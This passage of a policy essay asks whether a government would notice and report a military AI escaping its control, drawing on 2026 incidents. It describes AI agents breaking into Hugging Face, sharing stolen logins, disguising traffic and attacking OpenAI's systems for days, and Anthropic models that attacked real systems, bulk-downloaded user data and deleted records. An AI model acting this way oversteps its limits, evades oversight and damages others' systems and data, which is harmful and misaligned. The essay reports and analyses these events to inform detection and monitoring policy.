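An honest explanation can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of an exercise. After closer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. A company can publish a correction like this without much harm, but if a ministry changed its account in wartime, the enemy would probably assume that both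 versions were lies.

### Poor detection or unavoidable evidence?

Events in 2026 give some support to the expectation that detection would be poor. OpenAI saw early signs and misunderstood them, Anthropic overlooked an intrusion for months, and several victims noticed nothing. A military programme would have fewer outside observers than either company, and if a hospital began to fail during a war, there would be many other possible causes, including power cuts and bombing.

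The opposing argument is that an AI cannot do serious harm abroad without acting on computers there. People investigate when hospitals stop working, and governments at war watch their networks closely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised much of what they sent, but investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and worked out most of their content. The intrusions that victims missed were less disruptive than a hospital shutdown would be, but in one, according to Anthropic, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

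Outsiders would probably notice serious harm, as the optimists argue, but the pessimists have the better case that outsiders would not understand it, especially in war. In calculating whether a state should report, d has to be the chance that others discover the loss of control, which requires all of these steps.

If victims have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the intrusion, a 60 per cent chance of then tracing it to the right government, and a 30 per cent chance of then realising that nobody ordered it, the chance of all three is about 16 per cent. This is roughly half the level at which reporting became worthwhile in the worked example. These figures are illustrative, and all three probabilities would be higher for an AI that spread to many countries. Neutral governments could seize the computers it was using, and an AI that harmed everyone would be hard to mistake for a weapon aimed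 at one enemy.

### Would detection come early enough?

Sweden discovered the Chernobyl fallout after it had arrived and still had time to keep cows indoors. An AI's first victims may not have time to protect themselves. Once the agents could run their own commands inside Hugging Face, they took less than 13 hours to gain control of several groups of its servers, according to Willison. Hugging Face detected the intrusion quickly, within days, but by then the agents had access to internal data and passwords.

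Victims can defend themselves without knowing who is responsible. Before it heard of OpenAI's involvement, Hugging Face had closed the weaknesses, replaced the stolen passwords and advised its users to replace theirs. Similarly, the first hospital to detect an intrusion could warn the others, unless its government kept the details secret.

However, only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and they kept attacking OpenAI's own systems for six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. A ministry that knew its agent had escaped could stop any copies still running on its own machines, but outsiders would have to find copies elsewhere one at a time.

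A quick warning from the owner could have helped more than any outside detection. On 10 July, an agent found login details for 14 Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them with other agents. The break-in to Hugging Face's internal systems began the next day. If OpenAI had understood what was happening and told Hugging Face that day, Hugging Face could have cancelled the logins and perhaps prevented the worst of the attack.

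Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring service, independent of AI developers, that would work with government AI institutes to get access to evidence that companies hold. The service might shorten the delay between the first harm and an explanation, particularly if cloud companies shared what they saw. Countries at war would probably withhold their own data, so the service would depend heavily on data from neutral states whose computers the AI had used.
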